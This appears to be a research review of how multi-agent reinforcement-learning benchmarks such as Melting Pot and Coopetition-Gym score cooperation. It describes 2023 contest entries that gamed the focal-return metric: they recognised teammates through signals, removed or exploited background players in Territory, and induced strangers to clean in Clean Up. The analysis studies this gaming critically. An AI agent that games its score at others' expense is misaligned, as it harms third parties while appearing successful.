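Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) kept most of the protocol in *Bidirectional Distillation*. They trained agents on five substrates and reported focal return on the first five scenarios of each. Their method prepares agents for unfamiliar players by replacing some of the players during training with stand-ins, which alternate between imitating the learning agents and deviating from their behaviour. This exposes the learning agents to behaviour that ordinary self-play would never produce.

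Feng and colleagues rescaled the results between the worst and best of the six methods they compared. Their own method scored 1.00 in 22 of the 25 scenarios, so it was the best of the six there but did not necessarily do well. The scores also depend on the weakest method, which scored 0 in 23 scenarios. Without it, the lowest remaining score in the first Coins scenario would drop from 0.86 to 0, while a method at 0.88 would fall to about 0.14 and one at 0.97 to about 0.79. The 2023 contest avoided this by using the published Melting Pot 2.0 baselines as a fixed scale, on which an entrant could score above 1 by beating the best baseline.

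*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses six Melting Pot games, including Clean Up, Chicken and Stag Hunt, and appears to train agents on five and test them on the sixth. The original protocol instead keeps the game familiar and changes only the partners. In an unfamiliar game, an agent may fail because it misunderstood the rules rather than its partners.

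*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses only three of the official background agents in Coop Mining: a cooperator, a defector and a mixture of the two. It pairs one policy with each of them for 100 episodes. Because there is only one focal player, the evaluation can't measure whether cooperation within a familiar group breaks down.

The workshop paper that counted the non-zero-sum environments reports tests of agents in only four of them. These were chosen as the three where earlier models' results had varied least and the one where they had varied most. An average over four games chosen this way can't be compared with an average over the whole suite.

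Some projects use Melting Pot's games without its test. *CoDreamer* (2024), which studies communication between agents, left out the scenarios and gave every agent the sum of all the agents' rewards, in both training and evaluation. Collective return is therefore both the training reward and the metric, and the four Melting Pot games it uses become purely cooperative. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (Guo and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out background players. It uses Clean Up and two other games to check whether a single policy can play ten distinct characters. One of its measures is how often a program can identify a character from its behaviour. In Clean Up the program was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. This is a reasonable test for game characters, but it measures how distinct they are, not whether any of them cooperates.

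## How selfish and reward-sharing agents rank under each metric

For the 2021 Melting Pot paper, Leibo and colleagues trained selfish and reward-sharing versions of three learning algorithms. A3C and V-MPO are general-purpose algorithms, and OPRE was designed for games with several players. The paper lists each version's self-play score and its raw focal return in the test scenarios, so readers can compare how the same trained agents rank in self-play and in those scenarios.

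The agents trained in 21 games, but the comparison covers only 17 because reward-sharing agents get no learning signal in the four zero-sum games. Each version trained only once per game, so a difference in a single game may be luck, and a pattern shared by all three algorithms is better evidence.

The reward-sharing versions of the agents did worse than the selfish versions on the paper's average of rescaled scores. Leibo and colleagues concluded that maximizing collective reward often makes agents less robust to unfamiliar partners.

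### Level in self-play, behind among strangers

The table shows how often each version of an algorithm earned a higher raw return than the other, both in self-play in the 17 games and in 61 of the games' scenarios with strangers. Each algorithm counts once per test.

| Other players | Reward-sharing version earned more | Selfish version earned more | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training partners only (self-play) | 23 | 22 | 6 |
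| A minority of strangers (resident mode) | 29 | 35 | 2 |
| As many strangers as focal players | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| A majority of strangers (visitor mode) | 11 | 79 | 0 |

The two versions were level in self-play and fairly close in resident mode, but the selfish version was far ahead in visitor mode. Some of its wins were largely unrelated to playing with strangers. In the two Chemistry games, for example, the reward-sharing agents, which had mostly learned less in training, lost all 24 comparisons involving strangers. But even where the reward-sharing version had earned more in self-play, it earned less than the selfish version in 62 of the 97 comparisons involving strangers.

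The counts don't reflect the size of each difference, and they give more weight to games with more scenarios. Still, they are consistent with the public goods game, where giving raises focal return only if enough of the benefit goes to focal players. They are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that reward-sharing agents learn habits that work only with their training partners. Results from the individual games help distinguish these explanations.

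### A complete reversal in Prisoner's Dilemma

In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, changing the test reverses the ranking of the six agents. The table lists them in order of self-play score and gives the mean return per focal player in each test.

| Agent | Self-play | Eight copies of one policy | One visitor, seven cooperators | Six residents, two cooperators | Six residents, two defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
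| OPRE, reward-sharing | 22.8 | 21.9 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.6 |
| A3C, reward-sharing | 20.0 | 19.1 | 5.7 | 13.7 | 6.3 |
| V-MPO, reward-sharing | 18.6 | 18.3 | 6.0 | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| V-MPO, selfish | 7.3 | 7.2 | 21.3 | 10.8 | 7.0 |
| OPRE, selfish | 7.1 | 6.9 | 28.2 | 10.8 | 7.3 |
| A3C, selfish | 7.1 | 7.1 | 30.9 | 10.7 | 7.4 |

From each row of the table to the next, the self-play score falls or stays the same while the return from visiting seven cooperators rises, so the best agent on one test is the worst on the other.

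Self-play and the test with eight copies have no background players, so they rank the agents by collective return. The visitor scenario ranks them by one agent's individual return, so the reversal in rankings is between a group measure and an individual one.

The self-play scores are close to what full cooperation and full defection should produce. In the 2021 rules, one of the two players leaves after each encounter, so seven encounters reduce eight players to one. Leibo and colleagues write that an episode typically has four such rounds, or 28 encounters. Two cooperators earn 6 points between them and two defectors earn 2. Full cooperation should give each player $28 \times 6 / 8 = 21$ points and full defection $28 \times 2 / 8 = 7$. The reward-sharing agents had evidently learned to cooperate with one another, and the selfish agents had learned to defect.

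### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

In Clean Up, sharing reward helped with most kinds of background player. These players either always clean, never clean, alternate between cleaning and eating every 250 steps, or clean as long as at least one other player does.

| Agent | Self-play | Three visitors, four cleaners | Four residents, three free riders | Three visitors, four turn-takers that clean first | Six residents, one reciprocator |
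|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, selfish | 0.0 | 91.5 | 0.0 | 39.2 | 35.7 |
| A3C, reward-sharing | 36.9 | 380.3 | 3.5 | 156.8 | 144.9 |
| OPRE, selfish | 0.0 | 330.6 | 0.0 | 181.3 | 76.8 |
| OPRE, reward-sharing | 72.8 | 290.7 | 18.7 | 122.5 | 124.9 |
| V-MPO, selfish | 0.0 | 280.5 | 0.0 | 137.7 | 65.8 |
| V-MPO, reward-sharing | 188.6 | 354.5 | 28.4 | 185.1 | 250.5 |

Free riders reduced reward-sharing V-MPO's return from 188.6 to 28.4, but the selfish agents earned nothing in the same scenario because nobody cleaned the river. Agents that let others take advantage of them can therefore still rank first by focal return if the agents they are compared with collect no apples.

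Reward-sharing A3C and V-MPO also led when placed with four cleaners. This is more surprising, because the best policy there is to eat apples, which selfish agents already have an incentive to do. Selfish agents may get little practice at harvesting, since their own river stays dirty during training and few apples grow. Sharing reward during training may have made the reward-sharing agents better at collecting apples, regardless of its effect on their willingness to clean.

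In Clean Up, selfish OPRE earned more than its reward-sharing version among both the cleaners and the turn-takers. With two reciprocators as partners, it earned 134.4, compared with 42.0 for a random agent. Leibo and colleagues write that only reward-sharing agents learned to do significantly better than random in Clean Up, which is true of self-play but not of every scenario.

In Commons Harvest: Open, a sixteen-player game, the ranking changes as the number of uncooperative strangers grows. These strangers harvest without restraint and often fire the beam that removes other players.

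| Agent | Self-play | Fourteen residents, two strangers | Ten residents, six strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, selfish | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| A3C, reward-sharing | 51.2 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| OPRE, selfish | 16.2 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| OPRE, reward-sharing | 64.0 | 23.7 | 10.4 |
| V-MPO, selfish | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| V-MPO, reward-sharing | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |

The selfish agents earned about 16 apples each in every test, which suggests that they stripped the orchard early regardless of who else was there. In self-play, this was less than the 30 earned by acting at random. The reward-sharing agents earned three to four times as much as the selfish ones in self-play and kept a smaller lead with two strangers, but fell behind with six. The scenarios with two and six strangers are both in resident mode, so the ranking here depends on the number of strangers even when focal players are the majority.

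### Whether defectors explain the losses

Leibo and colleagues attribute the poor results of reward-sharing agents in Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky to the agents learning only to cooperate during training, which lets defectors exploit them in the test. Results from Commons Harvest fit this explanation well, as do those from the Prisoner's Dilemma scenario with two defectors, where the return of reward-sharing A3C fell from 20.0 to 6.3.

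The results for Stag Hunt in the Matrix fit less well. In the 2021 version, two players who choose stag get 4 points each, a player who chooses hare always gets 2, and a player who chooses stag against hare gets nothing. The game has three scenarios with strangers. Seven strangers play stag in the first and hare in the second. In the third, two focal players join six reciprocators, which play stag until a partner plays hare against them and then play hare for the rest of the episode.

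| Agent | Self-play | Seven stag players | Seven hare players | Six reciprocators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, selfish | 29.8 | 34.2 | 28.6 | 39.3 |
| A3C, reward-sharing | 26.0 | 20.9 | 6.6 | 24.0 |
| OPRE, selfish | 29.5 | 34.1 | 26.4 | 40.4 |
| OPRE, reward-sharing | 41.6 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 27.7 |
| V-MPO, selfish | 26.8 | 29.8 | 20.8 | 33.0 |
| V-MPO, reward-sharing | 25.4 | 18.1 | 3.7 | 25.7 |

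An agent that always plays stag should do badly among seven hare players, and all three reward-sharing agents did. Among seven stag players, none of whom defect, its choice should match everyone else's. But reward-sharing OPRE earned only 16.4 with these partners, less than half of the selfish version's 34.1, although it had earned 41.6 with its training partners.

The same problem appears in Prisoner's Dilemma. Reward-sharing A3C earned 20.0 with its training partners but 5.7 with seven unfamiliar agents that almost always cooperate. In Bach or Stravinsky, players earn points only when they make the same choice, though half prefer one option and half the other. Among seven players who all choose Bach, selfish A3C earned 8.3 and reward-sharing A3C earned 1.9, although their self-play scores were 10.8 and 10.2. The reward-sharing agent only had to choose Bach too, so its low score looks like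 a failure to adapt rather than misplaced trust.

The rule about who leaves the game after an encounter may explain some of these losses. In Prisoner's Dilemma, let $p$ be the share of cooperate tokens that one player holds and $q$ the share that the other holds. With the 2021 payoffs, they earn

$$u_1 = 1 - p + 3q, \qquad u_2 = 1 - q + 3p,$$

so $u_1 - u_2 = 4(q-p)$. The player with the larger share of cooperate tokens earns less and therefore has to leave. A single stray defect token in the partner's inventory is enough to send a full cooperator out of the game. If the payoffs are equal, the player hit by the beam leaves, so it also pays to fire first. In Stag Hunt the difference is $2(q-p)$, with $p$ and $q$ as the shares of stag tokens, so the player more committed to stag leaves.

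A selfish agent has a reason to avoid leaving, because it earns nothing while it is away. An agent that learns from the group's mean reward has much less reason, because the player who stays keeps earning points for both. This indifference doesn't lower the group's return in self-play. Among strangers, however, a focal player that leaves could miss most of its encounters, and focal return would count only that player's reward. A visitor that cooperated once in each of the four rounds and then left would earn at most 12 points in Prisoner's Dilemma, far below the 20.0 earned in self-play. Reward-sharing A3C earned even less, so it must also have met few partners or left before some rounds were under way.

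Leibo and colleagues did not test this explanation. Recordings of the episodes could show who fired first, but average returns cannot. The cause of the loss matters because an agent that loses points by cooperating too readily needs to learn when to cooperate, while one that loses them by being slow to fire only needs to learn a detail of the game.

### What happened to the background players

Leibo and colleagues also measured the background players' returns, excluding zero-sum games and resident scenarios. In the remaining scenarios, background players earned more on average alongside the reward-sharing version of each algorithm than alongside the selfish one. Selfish agents had their largest lead on focal return in these same kinds of scenarios, so reward sharing tended to lower the tested agents' scores and raise those of their partners.

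Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking were exceptions. Both need several players to do their part, and the reward-sharing agents had not learned to do theirs, perhaps because of the lazy agent problem.

It is harder to tell which version produced the higher collective return. In the visitor scenario of Prisoner's Dilemma, switching from selfish to reward-sharing A3C lowered the visitor's return by $30.9 - 5.7 = 25.2$ points. The total for all eight players would rise only if the seven background players gained more than 3.6 points each on average. Leibo and colleagues published the background returns as rescaled scores, which cannot be added to the focal returns because those are in points.

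In Chicken in the Matrix, a visitor can benefit background players while lowering the total return. Two players who choose "dove" get 3 points each, and two who choose "hawk" get nothing. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets 2. If a visitor meets a dove, playing dove instead of hawk raises its partner's payoff from 2 to 3 but lowers its own from 5 to 3, so the pair's total falls from 7 to 6. If the partner is a hawk, playing dove raises the partner's payoff from 0 to 5 and the total from 0 to 7. A visiting dove therefore scores higher than a visiting hawk on background return in both cases, but on collective return only when the partner is a hawk.

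Leibo and colleagues also measured equality among the background players, computed from their positive returns with an index like the one Perolat and colleagues used. Reward-sharing agents usually did not reduce equality. The main exception was again Chicken, where they greatly raised the background players' average return but made the returns slightly more unequal. Leibo and colleagues suggest that some background players found a cooperative visitor to exploit and others did not.

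Background players can earn a high return even if the visitor hasn't learned to help. In the matrix games, a visitor that leaves after its first encounter lets its partner stay and collect points from others. If this happened often, part of the background players' gain would come from the visitor's early exits, which also lowered its own return. Comparing each player's number of encounters, as well as its points, would help to distinguish this gain from the effect of learned helping.

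### What changed in Melting Pot 2.0

When Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison for the 2022 edition, reward-sharing agents again did worse overall. They again did best in Clean Up, and also led in Commons Harvest: Open and Commons Harvest: Partnership. But they now also had the best average across scenarios in Prisoner's Dilemma and in Stag Hunt. In 2021, the reward-sharing versions had lost 15 of the 18 comparisons with strangers in Prisoner's Dilemma and all nine in Stag Hunt.

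Several changes to the games could have contributed to this. The old rule in the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma may have penalized full cooperators by sending them out of the game. Both players now leave, which would remove that disadvantage. The higher reward for defecting against a cooperator should have had the opposite effect. Agapiou and colleagues also added two-player versions of both games in which the same pair meets repeatedly, so a partner can respond to how the agent treated it.

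The agents also changed. A3C (renamed ACB) and OPRE gained PopArt, a component V-MPO already had. PopArt rescales an agent's estimates of future reward so that the same learning settings work in games with large and small rewards. This might matter particularly for reward sharing, because averaging over a group shrinks the reward for each apple or encounter, but neither edition compared the selfish and reward-sharing versions with and without PopArt under otherwise equal conditions.

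Agapiou and colleagues also retuned the learning settings after moving training to different hardware. They chose settings on a limited set of games, using the collective return of agents that trained together and the focal return of exploiters. They kept the test fair by not using the tested agents' scores among strangers. However, this tuning meant that collective return influenced the agents before anyone scored them by focal return.

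The 2022 results average three training runs per game instead of one, so they are somewhat less affected by luck. They also cover more than 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios, including many situations that the first edition did not. Because these changes were made together, we cannot tell from comparing the two editions which of them helped the reward-sharing agents in Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt.

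Both papers conclude that a successful agent would have to balance its own interest and the group's according to the circumstances, but their experiments compare only agents that are either fully selfish or fully reward-sharing throughout training. Guo and colleagues found that partial sharing worked best in several games, though they tested each agent only with the partners it had trained with.

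### Three training rewards in Coopetition-Gym

A newer benchmark, *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026), lets researchers switch the training reward while keeping the rest of the game the same. It has 20 games based on business relationships that mix cooperation and competition, such as joint ventures and app stores. At each step, an agent chooses a single number that represents how much it cooperates. The paper is a May 2026 preprint by the platform's creators, who derived the games from four of their earlier reports.

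The game first works out a payoff $\pi_i$ for each of its $n$ agents. The training program then turns these payoffs into rewards in one of three ways:

$$r_i^{\text{private}} = \pi_i, \qquad r_i^{\text{integrated}} = \pi_i + \sum_{j \neq i} D_{ij}\pi_j + M_i, \qquad r_i^{\text{cooperative}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\pi_j.$$

The private and cooperative rewards correspond to selfish and reward-sharing training. In the integrated reward, $D_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s payoff, and $M_i$ is a further adjustment. Two agents can weight each other's payoffs differently. In a game modelled on the Samsung-Sony joint venture, Sony gives Samsung's payoff a weight of 0.86, and Samsung gives Sony's a weight of 0.64. Pant and Yu base these weights on how much each company depended on the other, not on how much it cared about the other's success.

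They trained 16 algorithms with each of the three rewards, using seven random seeds. Seven are independent learners. The other nine use centralized training, in which the part of the program that evaluates an agent's actions has access to every agent's observations. After training, every agent acts on its own observations.

In 11 of the 20 games, switching from private to integrated reward changed whether independent learners or centralized training performed best. In nine of those 11, independent learners led under private reward and centralized training led under integrated reward. One of the nine was the game modelled on Apple's App Store, where centralized training also led under cooperative reward. In the paper's opening summary, however, the direction is reversed, with centralized training ahead under private reward. The number of changes is therefore more reliable than the claim about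 which kind of algorithm each reward favours.

Under the integrated reward alone, the lead also depended on the kind of game. The table compares the best algorithm from each group.

| Main feature of the games | Best centralized return | Best independent return | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on one another | 69,630 | 65,551 | Centralized, 6% |
| Trust | 60,792 | 65,368 | Independent, 8% |
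| Team production and loyalty | 1,138,192 | 1,272,467 | Independent, 12% |
| Reciprocity | 125,819 | 122,208 | Centralized, 3% |

Pant and Yu suggest that independent learners do better when the agents' own actions change how much they trust one another or how loyal they are. But earlier in the preprint, they say that a different pair of game types, trust and reciprocity, favours independent learners. This inconsistency makes the explanation harder to accept, especially for the reciprocity games, where the gap is small.

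### Separating the training reward from the metric

The leading agent may change between reward settings because the agents learned to behave differently or because the same behaviour earns a different score. The Melting Pot experiment rules out the second cause, since Leibo and colleagues scored both versions of each algorithm by focal return. In Coopetition-Gym, the reported return appears to use the same reward that the agents trained on, so behaviour and scoring can change at once.

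Some of the comparisons are still easy to interpret. If researchers average the returns of all the agents, the private and cooperative rewards give the same score for the same behaviour, because each average equals $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \pi_j$. Any change in ranking between those two settings must then come from what the agents learned. The average integrated reward, leaving out $M_i$, is different:

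$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^{\text{integrated}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq j} D_{ij}\Big)\pi_j.$$

This score gives more weight to the payoffs of agents on whom others depend. In the Samsung–Sony game, a point for Samsung counts 1.86 times in the sum and a point for Sony counts 1.64 times. Moving a point from Sony to Samsung would raise the score by 0.22 before dividing by the number of agents, although total payoff would stay the same. Switching to this score could therefore reverse the ranking of two groups of agents even if neither changed its behaviour.

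A clearer test would be to train agents under each of the three rewards and then score them all by the same set of payoffs. Researchers could report the total payoff, each agent's payoff, and the integrated score. Comparing total payoffs would show how the training reward affects the group, and comparing the other two measures would show how far the ranking depends on the metric.

Technical failures can also look like effects of reward sharing. In a game modelled on the Apache software project, three related algorithms broke down under the integrated and cooperative rewards but mostly kept working under the private one. Pant and Yu then did 135 shorter runs across all three rewards and three learning rates, and every run failed at the same early step. They concluded that the algorithms were unstable in this game from the start, and that the longer runs had differed because learning began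 later, which let some private-reward runs avoid the problem.

Seven training runs were not always enough for a stable result. When Pant and Yu added more seeds in a game about a platform and its developers, the average returns of four algorithms fell by 59 to 93 per cent. For two of the four, a statistical test supported the idea that runs split into two groups, one with high returns and one with much lower returns. The 2021 Melting Pot returns come from one run each, so a similar split there could have gone unnoticed.

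Coopetition-Gym also doesn't evaluate trained agents alongside unfamiliar learned partners, so its rankings are closer to Melting Pot's self-play scores than to Melting Pot's scenario scores.

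## What entrants optimized in the 2023 Melting Pot contest

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose a training reward and then measured how the agents scored. Entrants in the 2023 Melting Pot contest knew from the start that focal return would decide the ranking, and they could train or program their agents however they liked. They competed for $10,000 in prizes, so if agents could earn a high focal return without cooperating, an entrant was likely to find out how. Trivedi and colleagues, who organized the contest, wanted to learn how current definitions of cooperative intelligence affect the kinds of agents people build.

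### How the contest worked

The organizers picked four mixed-motive games: Clean Up (seven players), the Arena version of Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix (eight), Territory: Rooms (nine) and Allelopathic Harvest (16). Each team submitted one focal population per game, and a population could be a single policy that filled every focal seat. Agents could communicate only through their actions in the game.

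At first, teams could study 22 public scenarios, including the background players' code, and 73 teams submitted agents. During the ten-day practice phase that followed, teams received scores from 12 hidden scenarios and could adjust their agents in response. For the final evaluation, 23 teams each chose up to three submissions. Trivedi and colleagues ran these on 51 held-out scenarios for 80 episodes per submission (though *Beyond the high score* reports 20 episodes for eight weaker submissions) and counted each team's best result. They had drawn the 12 practice scenarios from the same 51, so teams had already tuned their agents to scores from nearly a quarter of the final test.

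The contest's scoring scale ran from 0 for the worst Melting Pot 2.0 baseline to 1 for the best. According to AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, the organizers averaged the scores within each game and then across the four games.

The scale had no upper limit, which helped specialists. A team that scored 3 in one game and 0.4 in the other three, well short of the best baseline, would average 1.05 and beat a team that scored exactly 1 in all four. Scores far above 1 were easiest to reach where the baselines had done badly, as in Clean Up with free riders.

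Eight of the 23 teams scored above 1, and a set of hand-coded policies came first. The 95 per cent confidence intervals of the leading teams hardly overlapped. The organizers also recalculated the scores with an interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of the episodes and averages the rest. The gaps between teams shrank but the ranking stayed the same, so a few extreme episodes didn't decide the contest. This check still includes every game in the average, so it can't show whether a team ranked high because of one or two games. The results for each game showed that this was true of the top two teams, which excelled in a few games and did very badly in others.

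### The winning program

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate program for each game. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes these programs and those of other leading teams in detail.

In Territory: Rooms, each player starts in its own room and can claim walls, which then give rewards at random times. A second beam can destroy walls and permanently remove other players. The winning agents began every episode with a fixed sequence of turns and shots of the claiming beam. If a neighbour did not perform the same sequence, they treated it as a background player. They then claimed the nearest wall that was free or belonged to a background player. From step 70, they broke through walls to reach other rooms. When they could reach a background player, they tried to get it within range of the beam, stayed out of that player's line of fire, and attacked during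 the delay after each of its shots.

An agent could see only four of the eight other players at the start, so the team added a signal for later meetings. When two players first came into view of each other, both had to fire the claiming beam. Agents also counted each player's shots. A focal agent needed at most eight, one for each other player, so anyone who fired more had to be a stranger. Southampton's 2004 programs recognized one another in much the same way, but their helpers gave up points for a leader, whereas every focal agent here could gain.

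The organizers watched recordings of the leading entries and found a clear case of this behaviour. Two focal agents worked together to remove the only background agent, then shared the territory.

The winning agents used recognition more constructively in Clean Up. They walked to the west wall and stood side by side. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others became harvesters for the rest of the episode. A cleaner switched to eating if it had seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if enough other players had been in the water during that time. The threshold was two other players for one cleaner and three for the second, so they did not both leave at once. Either went back to cleaning after three steps on the grass without seeing an apple.

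Lining up avoids Melting Pot's penalty for populations with a fixed division of labour, because identical agents can divide the work according to where they stand. The benchmark's designers wanted agents to divide the work during the episode, though perhaps not through a convention that unfamiliar agents cannot know.

Another team, monkey_king, used the line to identify and count the focal agents. When there were four or more, it assigned one to clean permanently and another to clean only when apples ran short. When there were two, neither cleaned permanently. This resembles the policy that led the focal ranking in the public goods example, which was to give only when focal players are in the majority.

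The organizers describe a Clean Up scenario whose background agents clean once a focal agent has started. The focal agents lined up, recognized one another, got the background agents to start cleaning, and then switched to eating apples full time. The organizers do not regard this as necessarily antisocial, and the total harvest can still be high if the background agents keep the river clean. But the background agents do the cleaning, and the focal agents get the same credit under focal return as they would if both groups took turns.

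The winning program was cruder in the other two games. In Prisoner's Dilemma, its agents preferred red tokens, the colour that monkey_king's agents collected when they switched to defecting. They did not try to recognize teammates there, so they would often have defected against one another. This fits the organizers' finding that the winner was among the weakest entries in that game. In Allelopathic Harvest, its agents ate ripe berries, replanted others as red, and fired at green players within range. Berries ripen faster when one colour dominates, so a visitor to a population that plants green would do better to plant green too, but these agents kept planting red.

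### Entries that learned

Several leading teams trained their agents. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration* (Qin, Deng and Deng, 2024) describes the entry of team rookie, which by its account came second overall and first in Clean Up. The team added up its agents' individual rewards and trained on the total, using value decomposition to estimate each agent's share.

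An agent trained on a total is rewarded for helping other players only if their rewards are included in that total. In Clean Up, four learning agents trained with one scripted selfish player. If the total covered only the learners, it was four times their focal return, so they were trained on the contest's own metric. In Territory: Rooms, one agent trained alone, so the total was its own reward.

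Qin and colleagues also added rules by hand. In Territory, their agents first coloured only the middle of the wall in each direction, used this pattern to recognize one another, and then tried to take over other players' land. In Prisoner's Dilemma, the team wanted its agents to cooperate with one another and to cooperate less or defect with background players. Each agent became a pure cooperator or a pure defector when it entered the game, and the defectors could not start an encounter, which kept them from attacking teammates.

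The exception was Clean Up, where the team used almost no hand-written strategy apart from penalties for waiting around in places with nothing to do. This was its best game, which agrees with the earlier Melting Pot results, in which reward-sharing agents did best in Clean Up. In Allelopathic Harvest, the team had swapped the codes for red and blue and noticed only on the last day. It did badly in that game but still came second overall, another sign of how much a high score in one game could make up for low scores in others.

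Team Tess-v1 designed a new training reward for each game. In Clean Up, agents that had cleaned during the last ten steps received a reward whenever any agent ate an apple. This promptly rewarded cleaners for work whose benefit otherwise arrives late and goes to others. In Prisoner's Dilemma, agents earned 1 point for picking up a cooperate token, lost 1 for a defect token, and earned 30 for an encounter in which they cooperated. In Territory, they earned 0.75 for capturing a wall and 1 for killing another player. The team therefore trained its agents to cooperate in one game and kill in another, and both behaviors could raise the score.

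The third learned entry, from MeltingTeam, shared rewards more directly. In Clean Up, each agent learned from the group's average reward, with a small bonus for each patch of dirt it removed. In Prisoner's Dilemma, agents received 3 points when both players cooperated and nothing otherwise, so they learned to cooperate with everyone. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the team believed that the best agent would cooperate with focal players and defect against background players, but found it too hard to distinguish the two groups using the images. It settled for universal cooperation because that scored better on average than universal defection.

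MeltingTeam and rookie reached the same view of the best strategy in Prisoner's Dilemma, and Marlshmallows built something similar in Territory. The three teams used quite different methods, so the similarity probably came from the score they were all optimizing.

### Returns of the background players

Trivedi and colleagues compared the focal and background returns of the top 12 teams. Teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low returns, and the problem was worst among the hand-coded and rule-based entries. The organizers then repeated the comparison for each game and concluded that focal return should be used alongside other measures.

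This comparison between teams is fair because they all faced the same background players. However, a low background return does not always indicate bad conduct. In Territory, a lone aggressor's return falls when focal residents defend themselves, and few people would call that a failure to cooperate. The returns of background players that are passive or willing to cooperate are better evidence of harm.

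Tešić and colleagues approached the question from the focal scores alone in *Beyond the high score*. They used labels that mark which scenarios call for reciprocity, following a convention, or other cooperative abilities. For each submission, their model estimates a base level $\rho$ and an ability $\theta_j$ for each of seven such demands. The expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

$$\Lambda = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\big[(1-\delta_j)\,\rho + \delta_j\,\theta_j\big],$$

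where $\delta_j$ is 1 if the scenario makes demand $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The abilities multiply, so strength in one cannot make up for a complete lack of another.

For the winning team's top submission, $\rho$ was 0.837 and the estimate for reciprocity was 0.416. A submission from a lower-ranked team had a base level of 0.806 and a reciprocity estimate of 0.834. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

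| Scenario demands | Winning submission | Lower-ranked submission |
|---|---|---|
| None of the seven | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Reciprocity only | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The winner leads in scenarios that require none of these abilities and falls behind in those that require reciprocity. More generally, Tešić and colleagues found that, among entries whose scores the model could predict reasonably well, higher-scoring ones tended to have higher base levels but not consistently higher abilities. Some learned entries, not only hand-coded policies, had high base levels.

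The ability estimates come from focal returns, though, not from observing the agents' behavior. An agent that tricked reciprocators into cleaning the river would get a high estimate for reciprocity if this earned it enough apples. The winner's estimate for visiting was close to 1, but this means only that it lost few points by being in the minority. The labels are also imperfect. Some demands occur in only a few scenarios, and the model leaves out demands that were associated with higher scores. The estimates help show where an entry earned its points, but the background returns and recordings are better evidence of how it treated others.

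### From a high score to cooperative intelligence

The organizers' definition of cooperative intelligence includes social welfare, but their score did not. To make up for this, they chose scenarios in which an agent can both reach its goals and promote welfare. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* announcement made the stronger claim that agents "must engage in cooperative behaviour" to attain a high per-capita return.

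This choice of scenarios guarantees that at least one policy earns a high focal return and promotes welfare. The announcement's argument requires every policy with a high focal return to promote welfare, which does not follow. Since $C = mF + (N-m)B$, a high $F$ does not by itself guarantee any minimum $B$. The rules of the game and the choice of background players would have to ensure that $B$ stays above some minimum, for instance by making background players retaliate when the focal agents harm them.

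This can fail in Territory, for example. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the nine rooms gives 1 point per step to whoever holds it, and that eight focal residents live beside one stranger.

| Outcome | Focal return per step | Background return per step | Collective return per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps one room | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| The residents remove the stranger and take its room | 1.125 | 0 | 9 |

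The scenario meets the organizers' condition, because peaceful residents earn a good return and the group earns as much as it can. But the residents score higher if they remove the stranger. The incentive to remove other players grows when focal players are in the minority. For example, a lone visitor that took all nine rooms would earn nine times its peaceful return.

Collective return, the organizers' own measure of social welfare, does not distinguish the two outcomes either. In the real game, the attackers would probably destroy some walls and lower the total a little. But if the stranger is one of the background players that do nothing, its walls presumably earn nothing until somebody claims them, so taking them raises the total. The minimum return and Nash welfare fall to zero when the stranger has nothing, so they would reveal the attack, as would the background return.

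The organizers could have looked for such cases before the contest. For each scenario, they could have trained one set of agents to maximize focal return and another to reach nearly the same focal return while minimizing background return. If the second set succeeded, the scenario's score would be a poor measure of how an agent treats strangers. This search could miss a strategy that a human programmer would find, so failing to find harmful agents would be weaker evidence than finding them.

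### Hand-coding, familiar scenarios or the metric

The organizers had assumed that learned agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not allowed for people writing programs that did. They thought that ranking teams game by game would have stopped anyone from winning on a few games, and suspected that the final scenarios were too similar to the public ones. They also concluded that several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial behaviour better than focal return alone.

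Both learned and hand-coded agents can exploit strangers, so blaming hand-coding is not enough to defend focal return as the metric. The entries that did most harm to background players were hand-coded or rule-based, and the organizers point out that the games had rules simple enough for people to work out and refine by hand. More complicated games might favour learning. Agents trained by ordinary self-play have no reason to treat strangers differently, because they meet none in training. This makes them less likely to exploit strangers, but it doesn't make them care about them. If a team adds other players to training, or rewards its agents for kills as Tess-v1 did, agents can learn to exploit strangers too. Hand-written rules can also favour cooperation. In Prisoner's Dilemma, monkey_king's agents sought cooperation and defected only after others had repeatedly defected against them.

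The similarity of the scenarios probably helped the leading teams. They could study 22 scenarios in full, and the hidden ones varied the same features, such as the number of focal players and the kind of reciprocator. Agapiou and colleagues had argued that testing with unfamiliar partners keeps researchers from mistaking agents' overfitting to one another for real progress. In the contest, teams could still overfit to the kinds of partner they expected. More varied scenarios would have made it harder to tune the thresholds in a program like the winner's Clean Up policy.

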